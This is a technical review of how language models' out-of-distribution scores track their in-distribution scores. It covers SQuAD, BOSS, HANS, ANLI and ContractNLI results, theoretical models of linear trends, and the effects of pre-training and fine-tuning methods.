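The best evidence that language models show a straight-line relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance is still the 2020 SQuAD study, because Miller and colleagues changed the source of the passages and kept the rest of the collection process nearly the same. They also ran the models exactly as their developers had submitted them. In F1 points, the slopes for the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon passages were all above 1.

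Those slopes seem to conflict with the shallow ones in BOSS, but most of the difference comes from the scale and from the range of models. On probit axes the slopes are 0.89, 0.84 and 0.95, all below 1. The fit is better on those axes for Reddit and Amazon, where R² rises to 0.94, and about the same for the New York Times. Two models show what happens on the Amazon shift:

| Model | F1 on SQuAD | F1 on Amazon reviews | Gap in points | Gap in probit units |
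|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (AllenNLP version) | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 0.59 |
| BERT-large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 0.58 |

The gap nearly halves in points but doesn't change on the probit scale. BERT-large is closer than BiDAF to the ceiling on SQuAD, but it isn't really less sensitive to the shift. The BOSS plots for named entities include models with an F1 near zero, and over that whole range the average slope in points must be below 1 if the best model scores any lower under the shift.

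Individual models can still fall far from the line. XLNet, the top model on SQuAD, lost nearly 10 F1 points on the New York Times passages, while BERT lost about 2. Another version of XLNet with almost the same SQuAD score did not have such a large drop. Training on more question-answering datasets raised one model, Delphi, well above the line on Reddit and Amazon, but many others trained on the same additional data stayed near it.

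Miller and colleagues also investigated what makes the new passages harder. They scored each model separately on different types of answer, such as names or numbers, then reweighted those scores to match the mix of types in the new test set. For Reddit, this predicted a loss of two to three points, but the actual loss was 14. Similar calculations predicted a loss of 1.9 points from sentence structure and almost none from the kind of reasoning required. So a changed mix of familiar question types does not fully explain the lines.

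### A Gaussian model

Older theory about learning under distribution shift does not predict such lines. It bounds the difference between ID and OOD accuracy by some distance between the two distributions. When that distance is small, the two accuracies must be nearly equal. The bound puts almost no constraint on OOD accuracy when the distance is large, so the theory does not explain why models that lose 15 points would fall on a line.

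Miller and colleagues, in *Accuracy on the Line*, constructed a simple setting in which they do line up. Each example is a list of d numbers, x, with a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The numbers are a fixed signal μ multiplied by the label, plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ:

x = y·μ + noise

A linear classifier has a list of weights θ. It computes the weighted sum θ·x and answers with its sign, so it is right when y(θ·x) is above zero. That quantity has a normal distribution. Its mean is θ·μ, the average margin by which the classifier is right, and its standard deviation is ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. The probability that it is above zero is

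ID accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ))

The probit of the ID accuracy is therefore the margin divided by the noise. Now let the shift multiply the signal by α and the noise by γ. The margin becomes α(θ·μ) and the noise γ‖θ‖σ, which gives

probit of OOD accuracy = (α/γ) × probit of ID accuracy

The slope does not depend on the classifier's weights, so every linear classifier lies on the same line, however well trained. If the signal shrinks to 70% of its original strength and the noise stays the same, a classifier with 80% ID accuracy gets 72.2% OOD, one with 90% gets 81.5%, and one with 95% gets 87.5%.

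A real shift would probably also move the signal in some new direction. Miller and colleagues add this as βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1 and β is the size of the move. The OOD probit then has an additional term,

(β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

which differs between classifiers and pushes them off the line. But in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, and θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is typically about 1/√d. In their simulation, with 100,000 dimensions, the additional term comes to about 0.05 probit units, or less than two percentage points for a model with 72% OOD accuracy. With 100 dimensions and the other settings unchanged, it would be about 1.6 units and would drown the line.

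### What the Gaussian result depends on

The probit scale is the right one because of the normal distribution, and the proof covers only linear classifiers on a task with two equally common labels. This may matter less than it seems, because nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which the proof does not cover, followed the same line in the simulation.

It matters more that the shift rescales the noise equally in all directions. Suppose, as in a simulation by Miller and colleagues, that some features have a noise variance of 1/200 in the training data, others have a variance of 1/2, and the shift adds 1/8 to both. The standard deviation of the noise then grows by a factor of 5.1 for a classifier that relies only on the low-noise features, but by a factor of 1.12 for one that relies on the high-noise features. If both have 90% ID accuracy, their OOD accuracies are 60% and 87%, so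 a single line can't describe them. This is the theoretical explanation for the finding that CIFAR-10 models no longer fell on a line when the researchers added Gaussian noise to the images.

In language, a quiet feature could be a spurious correlation such as word overlap between two sentences, which predicts the label well in one dataset but poorly elsewhere. The points for models that rely on it to different degrees would then scatter or form separate lines.

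The direction of the shift must also be independent of the classifier. Someone who knows the classifier can choose the direction that hurts it most, and then the additional term is no longer small. Adversarial test sets such as DynaSent and AdvQA come close to doing this. Results on AddSent give some idea of the effect. This attack adds distracting sentences to a passage and keeps whichever addition hurts the given model most. When Miller and colleagues ran their SQuAD models on it, the linear fit had an R² of about 0.73, compared with 0.89 or more on the natural shifts. Choosing the worst sentence for each model explains only part of the drop, since R² rose only to 0.79 when they picked one of the altered passages at random.

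Pre-training on text like the OOD test set also breaks the same assumption, because it makes the model's weights depend on the shift. The model can then end up above the line.

### Hardness, and the missing offset

The Gaussian line always passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%. It can be steep or shallow, but it has no offset. The SQuAD lines do have one. On the Amazon shift the probit slope is 0.95, and a line through the origin with that slope would put BERT-large at 91.6 instead of 80.8. (F1 on answer spans isn't accuracy on a two-way choice, so the theory doesn't strictly apply, but an error of 11 points is too large to blame on that.)

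Recht and colleagues had a different model in their 2019 ImageNet paper, and it does produce an offset. Each example has a hardness h, each model has a skill s, and the model gets the example right with probability Φ(s − h). If hardness is normally distributed with mean m and variance v, the model's accuracy is

Φ((s − m) / √(1 + v))

If the shift raises the mean hardness and leaves the variance unchanged, every model's probit falls by the same amount. The line then has a slope of 1 and lies below the diagonal on probit axes. The Amazon reviews came close to this, with the probits of BiDAF and BERT-large both falling by just under 0.6. A change in the variance would also change the slope.

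Nobody knows what hardness is, an objection Miller and colleagues raise in *Accuracy on the Line*. The failed attempts to trace the SQuAD drops to answer types or sentence structure strengthen this objection. The hardness model also assumes that a single number captures every difference between models, so that the same examples are difficult for all models.

### Models that make the same mistakes

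A related assumption can be checked directly. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the observation that image classifiers agree with each other far more often than their accuracies alone would suggest. In the extreme case, a better model correctly classifies every example that a weaker one does, plus some others. Mania and Sra call such a set of models ordered.

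Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right every example that a weaker one does. The middle model then gets 10% of the ID examples right that the weakest gets wrong, and the best gets another 10% right that the middle one gets wrong. If both groups of examples become 1.2 times as common under the shift, each 10-point step in ID accuracy adds 12 points of OOD accuracy, and the three models lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1.2. If one group instead grows to 12% of the OOD examples and the other shrinks to 8%, the middle model ends up two points off the line between the other two.

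Mania and Sra turn this into a bound. Let a and b be the two steps in ID accuracy, and suppose that the shift multiplies the share of each kind of separating example by a factor between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂. Then the middle model's distance from the line is at most

(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 × 2ab/(a + b)

plus small allowances for very rare kinds of example. The bound needs no normal distributions or linear classifiers, and it does not care how many examples all the models get right or wrong, since those move every point up or down together.

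Neither ordered models nor a mild shift is enough on its own to produce a straight line. In an example from Mania and Sra, three ordered models with 60%, 70% and 80% ID accuracy have 50%, 90% and 90% OOD, which puts the middle one 20 points off the line. If the three models instead make their mistakes independently, a shift no larger than the one between the old and new ImageNet test sets can change their accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model 16 points off. With ordered models, the same shift could move it at most 5.5 points off the line.

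Real models are only roughly ordered. Among 66 ImageNet models, the share of images that the weaker of two models got right and the better one got wrong was always below 9%, and below 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. If this share can be as high as 5%, the numerical version of the bound puts three such models within about 4 points of some line. That is useful but much looser than the observed fit on the probit scale, where no model was more than 1 point off.

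The theory explains the CIFAR-10 results less well. The shares of some rare kinds of example change so much between the old and new test sets that the simple bound guarantees little, yet the points still lie close to a line. So the two conditions are sufficient for a line but may not be necessary. The toxicity plots in BOSS may be a case where models fall on a line without meeting them. A model that always answers "toxic" and one that always answers "benign" never get the same example right, so they are as far from ordered as two models can be. Random mixtures of the two still lie exactly on a straight line.

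Mania and Sra also suspect that the probit scale's success may be due to luck in where the models fall within the bounds. On the ImageNet data, a straight line on probit axes had an R² of 0.998, but two straight pieces on ordinary axes reached 0.997. On a plot in plain percentages, a smooth probit curve and a line with one bend can therefore be almost impossible to tell apart.

### What this leaves open for fine-tuned language models

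Neither account predicts which shifts will produce lines. Miller and colleagues concede this for their own model and for the hardness model. Mania and Sra's conditions can only be checked after someone has labelled the new data and run the models on it, and by then the results can be plotted directly. Mania and Sra checked the conditions only on image classifiers. Checking them for language models would require example-by-example predictions on suites like BOSS and GLUE-X.

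The role of model size is also unexplained. In the Gaussian model the slope depends only on the shift, so T5-small and T5-large should share a line. If the two sentiment lines are real and not a product of unbalanced labels, the models must rely on different features, or different examples must be hard for them, and the theory doesn't explain why making the same model larger would cause either difference.

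Mania and Sra leave open why models make similar mistakes, and whether the cause is the training data or the type of model. For fine-tuned language models, another possible cause is what the model learned before fine-tuning. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports some evidence for this from 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. When a fine-tuned model failed on subjects not covered in fine-tuning, its wrong answers tended to match those of a probe, a simple readout of the model's internal state from before fine-tuning. If pre-training shapes errors in this way, models with similar pre-training data could fail on the same examples, and so fall on one line, whatever their fine-tuning data, but nobody has tested this prediction yet.

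Both the Gaussian and the hardness model also treat a language model's distance from the line as noise. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, give a reason to doubt this. They scored OLMo2 and OPT models on several OOD test sets during fine-tuning, then used regression to remove the part of each score explained by the ID score. If a single skill determined all the scores, the remainders, or residuals, should be uncorrelated across test sets. Instead, they were positively correlated for some pairs of test sets and negatively correlated for others, and the sign depended strongly on the model.

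## Bends and V-shapes, and whether they are real

Six of the 15 BOSS shifts follow a bent line. As the in-distribution score increases, the OOD score rises slowly and then fast on the three question-answering shifts, and falls and then rises on the three natural language inference (NLI) shifts. Neither the Gaussian model nor the hardness model predicts these shapes, and a forecast from the early part of either curve would be badly wrong. But much of the bending comes from the percentage scale and from how people built the test sets.

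### The two patterns

Yuan and colleagues call the first pattern Type II. They train models on SQuAD, where F1 scores range from near zero to 93. Scores on the other datasets rise slowly until the SQuAD score reaches a turning point, then rise faster. The bend is sharpest on SearchQA, which pairs *Jeopardy!* questions with Google search results, and gentlest on NewsQA, which has questions about CNN articles.

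Type III is the V-shaped pattern. It appears in models trained on MNLI, where they decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. As MNLI accuracy rises, accuracy on ANLI, ContractNLI and WANLI first drops and then recovers. The drop is gentler than the recovery on ANLI but steeper on the other two.

The bend and the V-shape both come from pooled plots with the outliers removed. A line with a free turning point always fits at least as well as a straight one, and Yuan and colleagues don't report how much better their bent lines fit.

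### Shortcuts before the task

For Type II, they suggest that models first learn spurious correlations, which raise the score on SQuAD but help little elsewhere. Later the models learn the task itself, and both scores rise.

The idea comes from Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), who studied BERT and RoBERTa in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. Such overlap usually means entailment in MNLI, but often doesn't in HANS. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not entail "The manager saw the tourists". Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

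Tu and colleagues traced the late gains to a small number of training examples. Of MNLI's 393,000 pairs, 727 are non-entailment pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The training loss on examples like these took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero, much longer than the average loss. To test whether these examples mattered, the researchers removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most pre-trained models did no better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause a similar drop.

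This is good evidence that models learn the common pattern before the exceptions, and that they do better on HANS because of the exceptions in the training data. It is weaker evidence about the bends in BOSS. Tu and colleagues studied NLI and paraphrase detection, not question answering, and NLI is the one task for which Yuan and colleagues prefer a different explanation. The timing differs too, because HANS accuracy improved after MNLI accuracy had stopped rising, which would be a nearly vertical climb at the right-hand edge of a scatter plot, whereas in BOSS the two scores rise together after the turning point.

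The turning point should also depend on how hard the exceptions are to learn. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on HANS and on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings. One such pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" With the same number of training examples, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. A shift that depends on PAWS-like exceptions might never reach its turning point with ordinary training data.

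Researchers could test the explanation for question answering by picking a likely shortcut, such as choosing the phrase nearest to words from the question, and splitting the SQuAD test set by whether the shortcut gives the right answer. If the explanation is right, scores on the questions where the shortcut fails should stay low until the turning point and then rise with the OOD score. Removing questions of this kind from the training data should also remove the steep part of the curve.

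Later work gives more support to the role of the exceptions than to the order of learning. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) found MNLI examples on which a RoBERTa model's confidence in the right answer varied a lot during training, and had GPT-3 write new examples with similar patterns. People then labelled the new examples and sometimes revised them. RoBERTa-large trained on this new dataset did 11% better on HANS and 9% better on ANLI than when trained on MNLI, which is four times as large.

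*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tests Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It compares supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from preferences, DPO and KTO, at low and high levels of a spurious feature. On one instruction-following task, average accuracy after DPO was 40.1% at the 10% level and 37.1% at the 90% level. At the 90% level, KTO did best (39.9%) and supervised fine-tuning did worst (32.9%). These figures are for finished models, so they can't show whether the models learned the shortcut first.

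### Distractor tasks

The explanation for the V comes from research on model size. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models, with 1 to 540 billion parameters, on eleven tasks from a contest to find tasks that larger models do worse on. As model size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one.

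They suggest that such a task contains an easier "distractor task" whose answer conflicts with the right one. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) illustrates this with negated questions. A model might identify a beagle as a type of dog (the distractor task) but fail to process a "not" in the question, as the true task requires. Small models can't do either task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task and confidently give the wrong answer. Large models do the true task. Yuan and colleagues propose that in NLI the distractor task is detecting word overlap or another spurious correlation.

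Wei and colleagues call their hypothesis speculative and did not test it. They warn that measuring performance on the distractor task alone would be an imperfect test, since that skill could help with the true task as well as interfere with it. The hypothesis does have some indirect support, because when they put one worked example in the prompt, the four tasks on which performance had kept falling became U-shaped or flat, as one would expect if the example showed the model which task to do. But these were prompted models of different sizes, with no fine-tuning and no ID score on the horizontal axis.

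The two explanations are closer than they look, because the same order of learning could produce a bend on one test set and a V on another. Suppose a half-trained model answers "entailment" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. If word overlap is unrelated to the right answer in the OOD set, this habit doesn't improve accuracy there and the curve is flat. If overlap usually goes with a different answer, the habit lowers accuracy and the curve falls.

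Researchers could test the distractor account on NLI by dividing each OOD set into examples where the overlap rule gives the right answer and examples where it gives the wrong one. If the distractor account is right, accuracy should rise from the start on the first group and fall only on the second. Yuan and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for these groups.

### Bends that come from the scale

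Before looking for a cause in how models learn, one should check that there is a bend to explain. The BOSS plots use plain percentages, on which a straight probit line usually looks curved. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.5, the curve is strong:

| ID score | OOD score | OOD points gained per ID point since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.1% | – |
| 50% | 6.7% | 0.23 |
| 70% | 16.5% | 0.49 |
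| 90% | 41.4% | 1.25 |

On a percentage plot, this would look like a Type II bend with a turning point at around 70%. The line is plausible, because at the 93.1 F1 that the fine-tuned T5 reached on SQuAD, it gives about 49%, close to the model's actual AdvQA score of 51.2.

Yuan and colleagues also publish enough scores for one larger model, T5-3B, to allow a rough check on real data. Its SQuAD F1 was 46.6 without fine-tuning, 57.7 after fine-tuning on five examples, and 94.4 after fine-tuning on the full dataset. Converting these scores and the matching OOD scores to probits gives two slopes per shift, "early" for the first step and "late" for the second:

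| OOD set | Early slope (points) | Late slope (points) | Early slope (probit) | Late slope (probit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| NewsQA | 0.42 | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| SearchQA | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

Measured in F1 points, the slope at least doubles on all three shifts. On the probit scale, the bend on AdvQA almost disappears and the other two shrink a lot. SearchQA still has the largest bend, but its late slope is 1.7 times its early slope, compared with 3.5 times in points. Three scores from one model are weak evidence, and F1 isn't strictly an accuracy, but the choice of scale seems to account for most of the Type II pattern.

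A floor on F1 could explain some of the remainder. A model that picks a plausible phrase from the passage will sometimes match all or part of the right answer by luck, so its F1 doesn't fall to zero. Suppose this floor is 10%, so that the OOD score is 10% plus 90% of what the line above gives. The OOD scores at ID scores of 50, 70 and 90% then become 16.0, 24.8 and 47.2%. On probit axes, the slope is 0.60 between the first two points and 0.81 between the last two. This bend is about as strong as the one on NewsQA, and it requires no change in how the models learn.

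### The bend on DROP

One bend does appear on a suitable scale. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) scored more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, using logit axes, which are very similar to probit ones. The trends were roughly straight on most datasets, but not on DROP, whose questions about Wikipedia passages were designed to require steps such as counting or arithmetic. DROP scores improved slowly as SQuAD scores rose to about 70 F1, and quickly beyond that.

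The change of scale can't explain this bend, but the mix of models might. The slow part consists largely of models fine-tuned on a few examples and the fast part of models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD, so the bend could come from combining two groups with different trends. However, Awadalla and colleagues found that models with an ordinary answer-selecting layer followed about the same average trend whether they had trained on a few examples or on all of them. If the two groups follow the same trend on average but not on DROP, the difference on DROP needs its own explanation. A model may have to become fairly good at finding the relevant part of a passage before it can do anything useful with the numbers there. Nobody has tested this by comparing DROP questions that need arithmetic with those that don't.

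The same study includes two of the three BOSS shifts, SearchQA and NewsQA. It found a flatter line on SearchQA than on other datasets but reported no bend, and it did not list NewsQA among the exceptions to the general trend. It left out adversarial datasets, so it has no result for AdvQA, the third shift.

### Chance and hostile selection on ANLI

The V on ANLI is small. Scores range from about 28% to 38%, and guessing gives 33% because the test set has equal numbers of each label. With 3,200 test examples, the standard error of a score near chance is about 0.8 points. Sampling error alone can't explain the whole ten-point range, but it makes the position of the turning point very uncertain.

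A more serious problem is how the examples were collected. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked people to write hypotheses that a particular model would misclassify. They did this in three rounds, first against BERT-large and then against stronger RoBERTa models. The test set includes only examples that the model got wrong and whose labels other people confirmed. All of these models were trained on MNLI, among other data.

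| Model, trained on SNLI and MNLI | MNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All of ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 19.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 31.1 |

BERT scored zero in the first round because it was the model that the writers had to fool. But it also scored below chance in the later rounds, when the writers had to fool RoBERTa models instead. So examples written to fool one model also lower the scores of other models that have learned similar things.

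This alone can produce a V. Because the opposing model was wrong on every test example, a new model can only be right where it disagrees with the opponent. An untrained model that guesses among the three labels agrees with the opponent a third of the time and is right on half of the rest, which gives 33% accuracy. Suppose a half-trained model has learned many of the opponent's mistakes and a better model makes fewer of them, with invented agreement rates of 50% and 40%. If the half-trained model is right on 58% of the examples where it disagrees, its accuracy is 29%. If the better model is right on 62% of them, its accuracy is 37%. Accuracy falls and then rises, even though accuracy on the examples where the model disagrees with the opponent rises throughout, from 50% to 58% to 62%.

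The shared habits may well be shortcuts such as word overlap, so this account is compatible with a distractor task. But we can't conclude from the V on ANLI that learning MNLI makes models worse at inference in general. A fairer test would score MNLI models on everything that people wrote for ANLI, including the examples that failed to fool the model, which Nie and colleagues kept in the training set. If the V disappeared, the selection of examples that fooled the model would be the cause.

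### Constant answers on ContractNLI and WANLI

In ContractNLI, each premise is a whole non-disclosure agreement, and the same 17 hypotheses recur for every contract. Yuan and colleagues report the same accuracy, 46.29%, for two models that had not trained on MNLI, T0-3B and T5-3B. The label counts explain the match. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, the 2,091 test items are 968 entailments, 220 contradictions and 903 hypotheses that the contract doesn't mention, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 46.29%.

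WANLI has unequal labels too, with 1,858 entailments, 2,397 neutral pairs and 745 contradictions. Always answering "entailment" gives 37.16%, which is exactly what T5-3B scored before fine-tuning. The score for a constant answer therefore depends heavily on which answer it is:

| Constant answer | ANLI | ContractNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | about 33% | 46.3% | 37.2% |
| Neutral or not mentioned | about 33% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
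| Contradiction | about 33% | 10.5% | 14.9% |

Giving any one of these answers every time would score about a third on MNLI. A barely trained model that switches from mostly giving one answer to mostly giving another therefore hardly moves along the horizontal axis, but its ContractNLI score can drop from 46% to 10%. The vertical axis of the ContractNLI plot covers almost exactly this range, from 10% to 45%. T5-3B also seems to have switched. After five-shot fine-tuning, it scored 11.24% on ContractNLI, close to the score for always answering "contradiction".

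This would explain why the three Vs have different shapes. The labels in ContractNLI and WANLI are unequally common, so a change in the most frequently predicted label produces a steep fall. The fall is shallow on ANLI, where such a change has no effect.

The depth of the V also counts against word overlap as the distractor task in ContractNLI. A contract is long enough to contain most of the words in any hypothesis about it, so a model that relied on word overlap would tend to answer "entailment" and score about 46%, well above the bottom of the V. A different shortcut could still be responsible. In MNLI, hypotheses with words like "not" are often contradictions, and such words are common in statements about what a party to a contract may do.

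The rising arm on ContractNLI is no more convincing. The fine-tuned T5 scored 37.1% and T5-3B scored 44.6%, both below the score for always answering "entailment". A T5 model that Yuan and colleagues trained on randomly edited text scored 65.6% on MNLI and 46.25% on ContractNLI, where it got one fewer item right than always answering "entailment" would. It probably gave nearly every contract the same answer, even though it had learned a good deal about MNLI.

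Document length may be part of the reason. In *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), 86% of the contracts exceed 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), a common limit for models of that period, while MNLI premises average about 20 words. If the T5 models read only the start of each contract, the relevant clause was often missing from their input. The task is reasonable, since BERT-base trained on contracts reached 84% on a per-hypothesis average, and the ten systems that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 scored between 74% and 83%.

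On WANLI the rise is real. The fine-tuned T5 scored 63.3%, 15 points above the best constant answer. The fall is doubtful, both because of the labels and because of how Liu and colleagues selected the examples. They kept the generated examples on which an MNLI-trained RoBERTa's predictions had varied most between epochs, and such examples will exaggerate any ups and downs during training.

Plotting the average of the three per-label accuracies, instead of accuracy over all examples, would settle much of this. A model that always gives the same answer would then score 33.3% on every dataset, so any V that remained would need a different explanation.

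### Which bends survive

Among the question-answering bends, the one on DROP is the most likely to be real, and there may be a weak case for the one on SearchQA. The scale, perhaps together with a floor, is enough to explain the bends on AdvQA and NewsQA. None of the three NLI plots is good evidence that accuracy falls because models learn a distractor task first. The late rise on ANLI does seem real, at least across model sizes. T5-3B scored only 1.2 points more than the smaller T5 on MNLI but 9.8 points more on ANLI (46.0% against 36.2%).

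Better evidence for both shapes comes from the HANS and PAWS scores that Tu and colleagues collected for models from 2020 and earlier. Each dataset targets one known shortcut, so a low score is easier to interpret than one on ANLI. The version of PAWS used here is built from QQP, the set of Quora question pairs on which the paraphrase models trained.

| Model | MNLI (ID) | HANS (OOD) | QQP (ID) | PAWS (OOD) |
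|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| ESIM, an older network | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT-base, results from earlier papers | 84.0 | 53.8 | 90.5 | 33.5 |
| BERT-base, longer fine-tuning | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

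The first ten-point gain in MNLI accuracy came with no improvement on HANS, but a further gain of less than five points came with an improvement of almost 15. The bend remains on probit axes, where the slope rises from about zero to about 2. Part of the bend is a floor effect, because a model that relies entirely on word overlap scores about 50% on HANS. The models in the flat part also had no pre-training, so the bend may be a boundary between models with and without it. But a single model, BERT-base, also shows late gains on HANS during one fine-tuning run, and removing the training examples that contradict the overlap heuristic eliminates those gains. This is more causal evidence than exists for any BOSS plot.

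The PAWS scores form a V, falling from 40.6% to 33.5% and then rising to 42.6%. The distractor account predicts this shape, because models that are better at matching words should do worse on PAWS until they also learn to notice word order. The evidence for the V is modest. PAWS has only 677 test pairs, so each score has a standard error of nearly two points, and the lowest score comes from an earlier paper that used shorter training. Without that score, the dip is about four or five points, and the models on its two sides differ in pre-training as well as in ID accuracy. RoBERTa-large doesn't fit the curve, though its results varied widely between runs.

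## How pre-training and adaptation method move models off the line

After training on IMDb film reviews, an LSTM (a type of network common before 2018) scores 91.3% on held-out reviews and BERT-base scores 91.8%. On the shorter reviews in SST, the LSTM scores 79.9% and BERT-base 87.6%. The two models therefore differ by half a point in distribution but by almost eight points out of distribution. Such gaps depend on what a model learned before it saw the labelled data and on how its developers adapted it to the task.

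### What pre-training changed

The figures come from *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks and colleagues), which compares older networks with BERT, RoBERTa and similar models from 2018 and 2019. The older networks started with pre-trained word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of single words) but had to learn how words combine from the labelled data. BERT and RoBERTa had already learned much of that from general text.

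The drop from ID to OOD score reflects both the mismatch between training and test data and the difficulty of the new test set. The researchers trained models in both directions, so we can separate these effects by comparing models trained on different sources on the same test set. The caption scores below are correlations, multiplied by 100, between the model's and people's similarity ratings for pairs of sentences.

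| Model | SST, trained on SST | SST, trained on IMDb | Image captions, trained on image captions | Image captions, trained on video captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 87.4 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 49.0 |
| Convolutional network | 84.8 | 80.0 | 81.8 | 51.9 |
| BERT-base | 91.9 | 87.6 | 91.8 | 85.8 |
| BERT-large | 93.6 | 88.6 | 92.8 | 86.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.6 | 91.0 | 94.2 | 90.4 |

On the captions, the older networks lose about 30 points when trained on a different source from the test data, while the pre-trained models lose only 4 to 6, so pre-training clearly helps there. On SST, the convolutional network loses 4.8 points and the pre-trained models lose 4.3 to 5.0, so the pre-trained models are hardly less sensitive to the change of source. They are just better at SST, whichever source they trained on. This advantage doesn't show up on IMDb, which is so easy that even a model that ignores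 word order gets 86%. A model can therefore lie above the line simply because the ID test is too easy to show how good it is.

The same check weakens the evidence that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, reduces robustness. On a reading-comprehension task, DistilBERT lost 10.2 points between CNN and Daily Mail articles, while BERT-base lost 6.6 and RoBERTa gained 0.7. But DistilBERT scored only 1.9 points higher on Daily Mail when it had trained on Daily Mail, so most of its drop came from harder test questions. The same difference was 1.5 points for BERT-base and 0.8 for RoBERTa.

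The reason pre-training helps is less clear. The amount of text can't be the full explanation, since the GloVe word vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of the text and the training objective also matter. RoBERTa was pre-trained on more data than BERT-large and usually did better under the shifts, but the two models also differ in other ways.

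### Fully fine-tuned models share a line

Among models with substantial pre-training, the choice of model matters much less. Awadalla and colleagues tested this in 2022 on more than 350 question-answering models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, including BERT, RoBERTa, T5, BART, GPT-2 and OPT, all of them now old. They measured OOD performance as the average F1 over the 15 datasets other than SQuAD, which cover topics including news, exam questions, film plots and medical articles. The baseline was a line fitted to the fully fine-tuned models on logit axes.

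Models with a span-prediction layer, which marks where in the passage the answer starts and ends, followed one trend regardless of architecture. Size also made little difference to effective robustness, as larger models within the BERT and GPT-2 families did not lie consistently further above the line. Larger models can still have better OOD scores, but by about the amount that their higher SQuAD scores predict.

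This makes it safer to pool model sizes in a question-answering plot than in the BOSS sentiment plots, where T5-small seemed to follow its own line. The sentiment case remains open, because an average over 15 datasets can hide differences on individual datasets. The architectures also had different pre-training data, so the effects of architecture and data could have cancelled out.

None of the parameter-efficient methods that Awadalla and colleagues tested made models noticeably more or less robust than training all the weights in the same format, although leaving most of the pre-trained weights untouched might be expected to help. The methods were prefix tuning (trainable vectors that the model reads along with the input), LoRA (small trainable matrices added to the existing weights) and two kinds of adapter. RXF and FreeLB, which train a model to withstand small disturbances of its input,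 did not lift models off the line either.

Yuan and colleagues got a similar result on BOSS in 2023, using T5 and DeBERTa. They compared plain fine-tuning with five methods meant to improve robustness. The averages below are calculated from their scores:

| Method | What it changes | OOD sets | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | Disturbs the inputs during training | 15 | +0.9 |
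| Label smoothing | Discourages complete certainty | 15 | −0.2 |
| Focal loss | Gives hard examples more weight | 15 | −0.4 |
| EDA | Adds randomly edited copies of sentences | 9 | −1.3 |
| Ensemble | Trains alongside a model of the dataset's biases | 9 | −10.5 |

Even FreeLB's small gain is doubtful. Over two thirds of it comes from AdvCivil (+6.1) and ContractNLI (+3.9). Both scores depend heavily on how often a model gives each label, and on ContractNLI the FreeLB model still scored lower than always answering "entailment" would. The average gain on the other 13 sets is 0.3 points. The EDA figure is uncertain too, because all four of its toxicity scores are identical to those for plain fine-tuning, which looks like a copying error.

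### Prompted models lie above it

Some models in the 2022 testbed were evaluated without changing their weights. In zero-shot use, a model receives only the passage and the question. With in-context learning, the prompt also contains worked examples, here one or four from SQuAD. Both groups lay well above the fine-tuned models' line, so they did better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD scores.

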